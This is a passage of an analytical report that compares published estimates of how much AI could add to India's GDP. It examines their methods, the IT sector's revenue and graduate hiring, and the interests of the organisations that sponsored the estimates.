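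Growth at the largest companies has been slow. In April to June 2026, their median revenue was about 0.35% higher than in the previous quarter after adjusting for exchange rates, according to ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026). At that pace, revenue would grow by 1.4% a year. ANI attributes the slow growth to the conflict in the Middle East as well as to AI.

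The next quarter was slightly better than investors had feared. Prokerala's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) reports a BNP Paribas analysis in which 60% of 15 Indian IT companies beat revenue forecasts for July to September. Their shares had fallen about 23% earlier in the year but rose by a median of 5% after the results. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) attributes the better-than-expected results to demand from banks and insurers and growing revenue from AI work.

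BNP Paribas concluded that the companies' revenue excluding acquisitions would probably be lower than the previous year's. Acquisitions would make up part of the difference, but they don't add to GDP because they only change who owns the acquired company's output. BNP Paribas also found that clients were demanding a share of the productivity gains, and that this was shrinking the companies' older business.

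Profit margins have held up better than revenue. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports that Tata Consultancy Services kept its operating margin at 24% in July to September and Infosys kept its margin at 21%, partly by using AI to raise productivity. But GDP can fall even when margins are steady. A company's value added consists mainly of its wages and profits, so if its revenue and wage bill both fall by 4%, its margin can stay the same while it contributes less to GDP.

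The largest companies' results may also overstate India's losses. Kotak expected their revenue to grow by only 0% to 2% in July to September from the previous quarter, but expected moderate to healthy growth at mid-sized firms. Work stays in India when a client moves a contract from a large Indian company to a smaller one, or when an American bank moves work from an Indian supplier to its own staff in Hyderabad. Measuring the country's loss would require data on all technology exports, including those from foreign companies' Indian offices.

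### Graduates who are not hired

Graduates whom companies never hire, like staff they dismiss, add to GDP only if they find productive work elsewhere.

Indian IT companies have traditionally hired many "freshers", graduates in their first job. The biggest companies are now hiring far fewer as AI changes the skills employers want, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026). Industry experts told CNA that this could leave India short of experienced workers later unless companies and universities do more to develop young talent. An estimate of AI's annual gain from present workers would leave out that loss, because graduates who go untrained in 2026 would not be available as project managers in the 2030s.

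AI is only one reason for the decline. The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) also cites over-hiring after the pandemic, so companies would probably have cut recruitment somewhat anyway. New jobs in manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and renewable energy could employ some of the graduates.

The effect on GDP depends on what those graduates produce instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new graduate would produce $15,000 a year at an IT company but takes a warehouse job and produces $5,000. GDP is then $10,000 a year lower, or $15,000 lower if she finds no work. For 100,000 such graduates, the loss would be $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. It would take 1.9 million to 2.8 million such graduates to cancel out Cognizant's $28 billion, far more than a single year's cut in hiring is likely to produce. But the loss would grow if companies hired fewer graduates every year and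 those they passed over stayed in less productive work.

Adding this loss to the fall in exports would count some output twice. If an exporter hires fewer graduates because clients pay for fewer hours, the fall in export revenue already includes the output those graduates would have produced. Anything they produce in other jobs reduces the overall loss.

In Cognizant's own research with Pearson, human resources leaders said AI performed 37% of entry-level tasks in India, compared with 33% globally, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Takes On More Than a Third of Entry-Level Work in India* (2026). Companies could respond by hiring fewer graduates, or by hiring the same number and giving them harder work, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of entry-level jobs have disappeared.

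Rajesh Varrier, the chairman of Cognizant India, argued in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026) that entry-level jobs would change, but that graduates would still have a place if companies offered the right roles and training. He may be right about the kind of work that remains, but jobs can also become scarcer as they change, and CNA's report suggests that this is happening at the largest companies. Cognizant sells AI training and recruits graduates, so it has reasons to be optimistic in public.

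If graduates move into more demanding work, their output could rise enough to make up for some of the lost jobs. To test this, Cognizant could publish how many graduates it hires in India each year, what they earn and how many stay for at least three years.

### Why the gains could still be larger

Lower prices can increase an exporter's revenue if customers buy enough extra work. In the Bengaluru example, the insurer's cost for the same program fell by 13%. If the insurer responds by ordering 15% more work, the exporter's revenue returns to its old level. If it orders 30% more, revenue ends up about 13% higher than before the price cut.

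Clients may well have work they have not yet commissioned. Many large companies still run old software because replacing it is too expensive, and smaller ones cannot afford custom software at all. NITI Aayog sees both as markets for Indian companies that use AI. It estimates that expansion into AI agents, software products, data centres and research could add $100 billion to $120 billion to annual revenue by 2035. That is more than Cognizant's high figure, but not all of it depends on AI, and revenue again overstates the contribution to GDP.

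With that expansion, NITI Aayog expects the industry to reach $500 billion to $580 billion in revenue by 2035, about twice its present size. The report also warns of a shortfall of $250 billion to $300 billion against the government's target. The outlook may be too optimistic because it relies partly on conversations with experts, and the chief executives of Tech Mahindra and Genpact were among the report's advisers.

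NITI Aayog also recommends that companies aim for efficiency gains of 70% or more and charge for results instead of hours. An exporter that became 70% more productive but still charged by the hour would need 70% more work from its clients to keep its revenue steady. If it charged a fixed price for each finished program, it could keep much of the gain, at least until competitors with the same tools offered a lower price.

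Equirus Economics made a broader case for India in June 2026, arguing that current AI tools, such as coding assistants and systems that automate office work, favour economies that rely on services. According to IANS's account, service-led economies such as India's would benefit greatly from higher productivity and lower unit costs. Equirus expects the benefits to be highly uneven, because factories need robots and other expensive equipment that take much longer to install than software.

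This argument is strongest for services that Indians sell to one another. If an Indian bank processes loans more cheaply, the saving goes to its owners, staff or customers, most of whom are in India. When a software exporter's unit costs fall, its foreign clients may get most of the benefit. The 23% of gross value added that comes from finance, IT and professional services includes both domestic sales and exports, so it doesn't measure how much of the gain India would keep.

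Equirus is more cautious about whether cheaper services will reach Indian households. Food, commodities and physical services such as haircuts and repairs dominate India's consumer price basket, and today's AI does little to make them cheaper. Households would therefore save little at first and have little extra to spend on other things.

Even Indian companies that keep the whole gain have to pay for the tools, often to American suppliers. Those payments are imports and reduce the companies' value added. If 52 million regular employees, the 36% with access in the earlier calculation, each used a $10-a-month foreign AI service, the total would be about $6 billion a year, more than a fifth of Cognizant's low figure. Cheaper models or Indian suppliers would reduce that amount, while AI agents that work for hours at a time could make it much larger.

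## How the figure compares with other estimates for India

Most other estimates of what AI could add to India's economy are far larger than Cognizant's $28 billion to $84 billion a year. The closest is from the Ayre Think Tank, which estimates that AI could raise India's GDP by $79.1 billion after ten years in a moderate scenario, according to IANS.

The larger figures come from consulting firms, technology companies and the Indian government, often working together. In a press release on generative AI, EY (2023) gives $359 billion to $438 billion for the financial year 2029–30. IBM Institute for Business Value's *From promise to power*, a May 2026 study with the government's IndiaAI programme, gives more than $500 billion by 2030. PwC's *AI's impact* gives $550 billion to $607 billion by 2035 for five sectors.

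NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, worked with the consulting firm McKinsey on *AI for Viksit Bharat* (September 2025), which calculates that wider use of AI could add $500 billion to $600 billion to GDP by 2035. The largest headline figure, $1 trillion by 2035, is in *The India AI Edge 2026* (2026), which the consulting firm Zinnov wrote with OpenAI and the venture capital firm Z47.

### What the totals measure

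EY's headline figure of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion is the total gain over seven years. The gain in the last of those years is $359 billion to $438 billion, and only this yearly figure is comparable with Cognizant's range. If the yearly gain had risen steadily from zero, the seven-year total would have been $1.4 trillion to $1.8 trillion, so EY must have assumed that the gains would grow more slowly at first.

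PwC's total covers only energy, education, agriculture, healthcare and manufacturing. It leaves out finance and information technology, where AI is probably most useful today. PwC also describes the total as "economic value", which has no standard definition. GDP counts each dollar of value added once, but a total of economic value might include both a hospital's savings and the sales of the company that supplied its software. PwC's figure is also nominal, meaning it uses 2035 prices. If dollar prices rose by 3% a year until then, $550 billion to $607 billion would be worth about $420 billion to $465 billion at 2026 prices.

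All these figures estimate what AI could add under certain conditions, rather than forecast what is expected to happen. EY's estimate assumes that India makes full use of generative AI across its industries. EY says the gain may be at the lower end of its range if fewer businesses adopt the technology than it envisaged, but if adoption is low enough, the gain could fall below that range.

| Sponsor | Headline figure | Period | Coverage | What the figure describes | Method |
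|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | $28–84 billion | Yearly, no target year reported | GDP, whole economy | Gain under "realistic" adoption | Employee survey, calculation not reported |
| Ayre | $79.1 billion (range $39.6–118.7 billion) | After ten years | GDP, whole economy | Gain in a moderate scenario | Apparently a fixed percentage of GDP |
| EY | $359–438 billion | The year 2029–30 | GDP, whole economy | Gain if India makes full use of generative AI | Judgement of EY's sector leaders, added up by sector |
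| IBM and IndiaAI | Over $500 billion | By 2030 | GDP, whole economy | Difference between limited and extensive adoption | Average guesses of 1,500 executives |
| PwC | $550–607 billion | By 2035 | "Economic value", five sectors | Potential gain | Economic model |
| NITI Aayog and McKinsey | $500–600 billion | By 2035 | GDP, 16 sectors | Gain if adoption speeds up | Analysis of tasks in about 850 occupations |
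| Zinnov, OpenAI and Z47 | $1 trillion | By 2035 | GDP, whole economy | Extra output India needs to reach a target | Difference between two growth rates |

### Growth targets reported as gains from AI

NITI Aayog began with the government's growth target. It calculated that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 if it kept growing by 5.7% a year, and $8.3 trillion if it grew by 8%. The $1.7 trillion difference is the extra output India needs from all sources. NITI Aayog attributes 30% to 35% of it to wider AI adoption, at least 20% to 30% to AI in research and development, and 15% to 20% to new technology services. If we take those shares as they stand, the remaining 15% to 35% would have to come from elsewhere.

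Other publications have derived larger totals for AI from this. Outlook Business added the gains from adoption and research to get $780 billion to $1.075 trillion. Including technology services would raise the total to about $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI May Add $1.7 Trillion to India's Economy by 2035* reports that a government year-end note put AI's potential contribution at up to $1.7 trillion, which is equal to the whole difference between the two growth paths. KPMG's *Artificial intelligence for Bharat innovation and inclusion at scale* (2026) also says AI "could generate" $1.7 trillion by 2035. The highest figure is in the headline of IANS's *AI could add $1.9 trillion to Indian economy by 2035*, although the two GDP figures in that article are only $1.7 trillion apart.

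The $1 trillion estimate from Zinnov, OpenAI and Z47 is also the difference between two growth paths. They use the same $8.3 trillion target but expect India to grow by 6.4% a year without a further boost, which would take GDP to $7.3 trillion. The shortfall in NITI Aayog's estimate is $700 billion larger because NITI Aayog assumes slower initial growth, which is unrelated to AI.

Zinnov separately claims that AI could add 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, starting from a GDP of $3.9 trillion, that would raise output in 2035 by about $0.7 trillion to $1.1 trillion, or 10% to 15%. Cognizant's high figure is far smaller, at about 2% of GDP, which would add only 0.2 points a year if spread over ten years.

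Some of Zinnov's own results suggest that such a large boost is a long way off. India ranks second to the United States in weekly ChatGPT users, but 76th of 118 countries in use per person. About 65% of Indian users' messages are unrelated to work.

IBM's figure of $543 billion is also a difference, in this case between the GDP gains that Indian executives expect from extensive and from limited AI adoption. Oxford Economics surveyed 1,500 executives for IBM and asked how much they thought AI would improve India's GDP by 2030. Their average answer was 3.02% with limited adoption, in selected parts of businesses, and 16.91% with "extensive AI-led business transformation". IBM applied both percentages to India's 2024 GDP of $3.91 trillion, got $4.028 trillion and $4.571 trillion, and subtracted the first from the second.

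Open's *AI Could Add $500 Billion to India's Economy by 2030* nevertheless presents the figure as AI's contribution to the economy. The executives' answers imply that AI would add $118 billion with limited adoption and $661 billion with extensive adoption, compared with an economy that gains nothing from AI. The lower amount is much closer to Cognizant's range, and limited adoption is closer to India's current situation, since 85% of organisations in the same survey were still running pilots.

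The method has other weaknesses. IBM left six years of ordinary growth out of the $4.028 trillion it calls India's expected GDP by 2030, so the IMF's estimate for 2026 is already higher. Few executives have any way to estimate AI's effect on a country, though they know their own companies. A few extreme answers can also pull up an average. If nine out of ten executives had answered 8% and the tenth had answered 97%, the average would still have been 16.9%.

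### Three estimates on a common basis

Percentages of GDP give a fairer comparison than dollar amounts, because the economy of 2035 will be much larger than today's. The next table compares Cognizant's range with three others. It uses EY's own percentages and divides NITI Aayog's dollar amounts by the $6.6 trillion GDP that the agency expects without faster AI adoption. The last column applies each percentage to a GDP of $4.15 trillion.

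| Estimate | Year | Share of GDP | Value in an economy of $4.15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant | Not reported | 0.7–2.0% | $28–84 billion |
| Ayre | After ten years | 1–3% | $42–125 billion |
| EY (2023) | 2029–30 | 5.9–7.2% | $245–299 billion |
| NITI Aayog, adoption only | 2035 | 7.6–9.1% | $314–377 billion |

Ayre's three scenarios for India, $39.6 billion, $79.1 billion and $118.7 billion, are almost exactly 1%, 2% and 3% of the country's 2025 GDP of $3.96 trillion. Ayre may therefore have assumed these percentages instead of working them out from Indian data. If it used the same percentages for all 56 Commonwealth countries, its ranking of India as the second-largest opportunity reflects only the size of India's economy. In that case, the closeness of Ayre's $79.1 billion to Cognizant's $84 billion would be weak support for Cognizant's estimate.

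The range of estimates is much narrower without the cumulative totals and growth targets. NITI Aayog's percentage is about four times Cognizant's highest, whereas the $1.7 trillion that others took from its report is 20 times $84 billion. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference, because Cognizant's range could refer to adoption in the next year or two, and far more Indians will probably use much better tools by 2035. But Ayre and NITI Aayog disagree about how much AI will do for the economy, since Ayre's optimistic estimate of 3% is also for ten years ahead and is less than half of NITI Aayog's lowest figure.

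For NITI Aayog's estimate, researchers split the work of about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities and estimated how much of that work AI, other software and robots would take over in each sector by 2035. They counted a technology as able to do a task if it could match the best quarter of human workers, and they allowed for the time needed to build and pay for it. The estimate also depends on the assumption that every displaced worker would find other work in the same sector and produce as much as before, or at most 20% less.

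Suppose AI takes over the work of 10 out of 100 equally productive clerks at a bank. NITI Aayog assumes that those 10 move to new banking work that adds 8% to 10% to the bank's output. In the formula used earlier for Cognizant's estimate, this is a pass-through of 80% to 100%. If displaced workers produced half as much in their new work as NITI Aayog assumes, its estimate of $500 billion to $600 billion would fall to roughly $250 billion to $300 billion. If pass-through were 17%, the share of extra code changes that reached finished software in the GitHub study, the gain would be about $85 billion to $102 billion, or 1.3% to 1.5% of GDP, which is within Cognizant's range.

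Pass-through in the whole economy by 2035 will probably be higher than 17%, since companies will have had years to reorganise. But 80% or more in every sector is very optimistic. A bank that needs fewer clerks may not have customers for more banking, in which case some of the clerks would have to leave the sector. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, warns against treating the number of tasks that AI could affect as a measure of economic gain: "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". NITI Aayog's estimate accounts for adoption separately, so its main weakness is in how it converts the work that AI takes over into extra output.

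EY's 2023 estimate depends more on judgement. Its sector leaders used their expertise and conversations with clients to estimate how far generative AI would cut costs and expand output in each industry. EY converted those effects into value added for each sector, summed them and included net taxes on products to get GDP. About 69% of the gain came from business services, finance, education, retail and healthcare. EY's percentages imply a GDP of about $6.1 trillion in 2029–30, in line with recent IMF projections for around that time, so EY's figure is not high because it overestimated the size of the economy.

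EY later used a different method for *The AIdea of India* (2025). Its researchers examined more than 10,000 tasks and judged that AI could fully automate 24% of them and greatly reduce the time spent on another 42%. They estimated gains of 2.61% in the organised sector by 2030 and 2.82% in the unorganised sector, and put the boost for the whole economy at 5.44%, roughly the sum of the two.

Adding the two percentages is valid only if each is a contribution to the productivity of the whole economy. EY's wording suggests that each is the gain within its own sector, in which case the gain for the economy is an average of the two, between 2.61% and 2.82%. With a GDP of $4.15 trillion, the sum would be worth about $226 billion a year and the average $108 billion to $117 billion. If the average is the right figure, the estimate from EY's task analysis is less than half of EY's 2023 estimate and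 only moderately above Cognizant's $84 billion.

PwC and NITI Aayog both estimate a gain of about $550 billion from AI by 2035, but PwC's estimate covers only five sectors, while NITI Aayog's covers the whole economy. PwC estimates that AI could raise output in those sectors by 14% to 40.5%, and even the lowest of these percentages is higher than NITI Aayog's gain for the economy as a whole. NITI Aayog expects $85 billion to $100 billion from AI in manufacturing and $50 billion to $55 billion in financial services, so most of its total comes from other sectors.

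Independent estimates for India are hard to find, and neither the IMF nor academic economists seem to have published a comparable dollar figure. The best-known academic estimate is for the United States, where Daron Acemoglu used the task method to estimate a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. The same percentage gain in India would be worth less than $42 billion a year, within the lower part of Cognizant's range.

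*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a study of AI's effect on research, gives two reasons why Acemoglu's result is modest. Businesses can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and most of the evidence on cost savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Both reasons have become weaker as AI has improved, so Acemoglu's figure is probably too low for the United States by now. That doesn't mean the much higher figures for India are right, since the office work that AI does best makes up a smaller share of jobs there than in the United States.

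### Nasscom's projection for 2025

Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, projected that data and AI could add $450 billion to $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, a target year that has already arrived. It published this range as early as August 2020, in a report that India's information technology minister launched, according to The Hindu. Articles often date the projection to 2022, when Nasscom published an index of AI adoption. IndBiz's *AI adoption will add $500 billion to GDP by 2025* (2022), a page on a government website, covered that index.

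The range therefore did not change in two years, even though the pandemic had disrupted the economy in the meantime and the deadline was closer. Nasscom had written that data and AI "could" add the money, but IndBiz's headline was more certain, with AI "will" add it. *Two decades of AI where does India stand today*, on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "is expected to".

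Published checks of the projection, by Nasscom or anyone else, are hard to find. The projection is difficult to check, first because it is unclear from the two newspaper accounts from 2020 whether the amount was for 2025 alone or for all the years up to it. Business Standard compared it to 10% of the $5 trillion economy the government was hoping for, which suggests a yearly amount. India's GDP in 2025 was $3.96 trillion, but the shortfall doesn't show that AI added less than projected, since many other things affect GDP and the exchange rate.

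If data and AI had added $450 billion to $500 billion in 2025, they would have accounted for 11% to 13% of everything India produced that year, and growth since 2020 would have been about 2.5 percentage points a year slower without them. Company surveys make it very unlikely that AI added this much. EY's 2024 survey of more than 125 executives found that only 15% of Indian enterprises were running generative AI in production, and in 2026 most of the executives Cognizant asked still saw no effect on revenue. IndBiz put expected AI investment in India at $881 million by 2023, and a yearly gain of $450 billion would be about 500 times that.

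The $450 billion to $500 billion would be easier to believe as a cumulative total, since spread evenly over five years it is $90 billion to $100 billion a year. "Data" might also include ordinary business statistics, digital payments records and other information that companies would have used without AI. Nasscom could fairly attribute some of the gain to these, and no one could separate that part from the rest of India's growth using GDP figures alone.

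Economists can't check the whole amount, because nobody can observe what India's GDP would have been without data and AI. The parts are easier to check. According to Business Standard, Nasscom's 2020 report attributed $60 billion to $65 billion of the gain to agriculture, the same amount to banking and insurance, and $90 billion to $95 billion to consumer goods and retail. The agriculture figure would be roughly 9% of the sector's output in 2025. Researchers could compare farms that used AI or data services with similar farms that didn't, multiply the difference by the number of users, and see whether the result was near $60 billion.

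The projection would still be hard to disprove because it covers only what AI "could" add. If the gain proved small, Nasscom could reply that businesses had not adopted enough AI to reach the potential. A conditional forecast, such as the gain in retail if 40% of retailers used AI by 2025, would have avoided this. Anyone could then have counted the retailers using AI and measured their output, and if the forecast failed, the results would have shown whether Nasscom was wrong about adoption or about the size of the gain.

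### Sponsors' interests

Almost every organisation behind these estimates benefits if Indian businesses spend more on AI. EY, PwC, KPMG and McKinsey advise companies on how to use it, OpenAI sells it, and Z47 invests in startups. Nasscom represents the industry that installs it. The government has allocated more than ₹100 billion over five years to its IndiaAI programme and has a political interest in showing that the money will pay off. IBM sells "hybrid" cloud computing, which combines public and private systems, and concludes in its study that India's ability to scale AI depends on it.

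These interests can affect a figure even when everyone involved is honest. Someone has to choose an adoption rate, assume what happens to displaced workers and pick a headline number, and several choices are often defensible. EY led its press release with a seven-year total instead of the gain in a single year. IBM could have led with the $118 billion its executives expected from limited adoption, but it chose the difference of more than $500 billion. Organisations can also withhold studies with disappointing results, so published estimates may be higher on average than unpublished ones.

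A sponsor's financial interest is only a reason to check its assumptions, because it doesn't show which of them are wrong or by how much. Cognizant benefits from AI spending much as IBM and EY do, yet its highest figure is less than a quarter of EY's lowest and less than a sixth of IBM's. Consulting firms also know things that outsiders don't, such as how many of their clients' AI projects have moved beyond the pilot stage. NITI Aayog published its assumption about displaced workers, and IBM published its survey questions and average answers, so readers can recalculate both estimates with assumptions they find more plausible.
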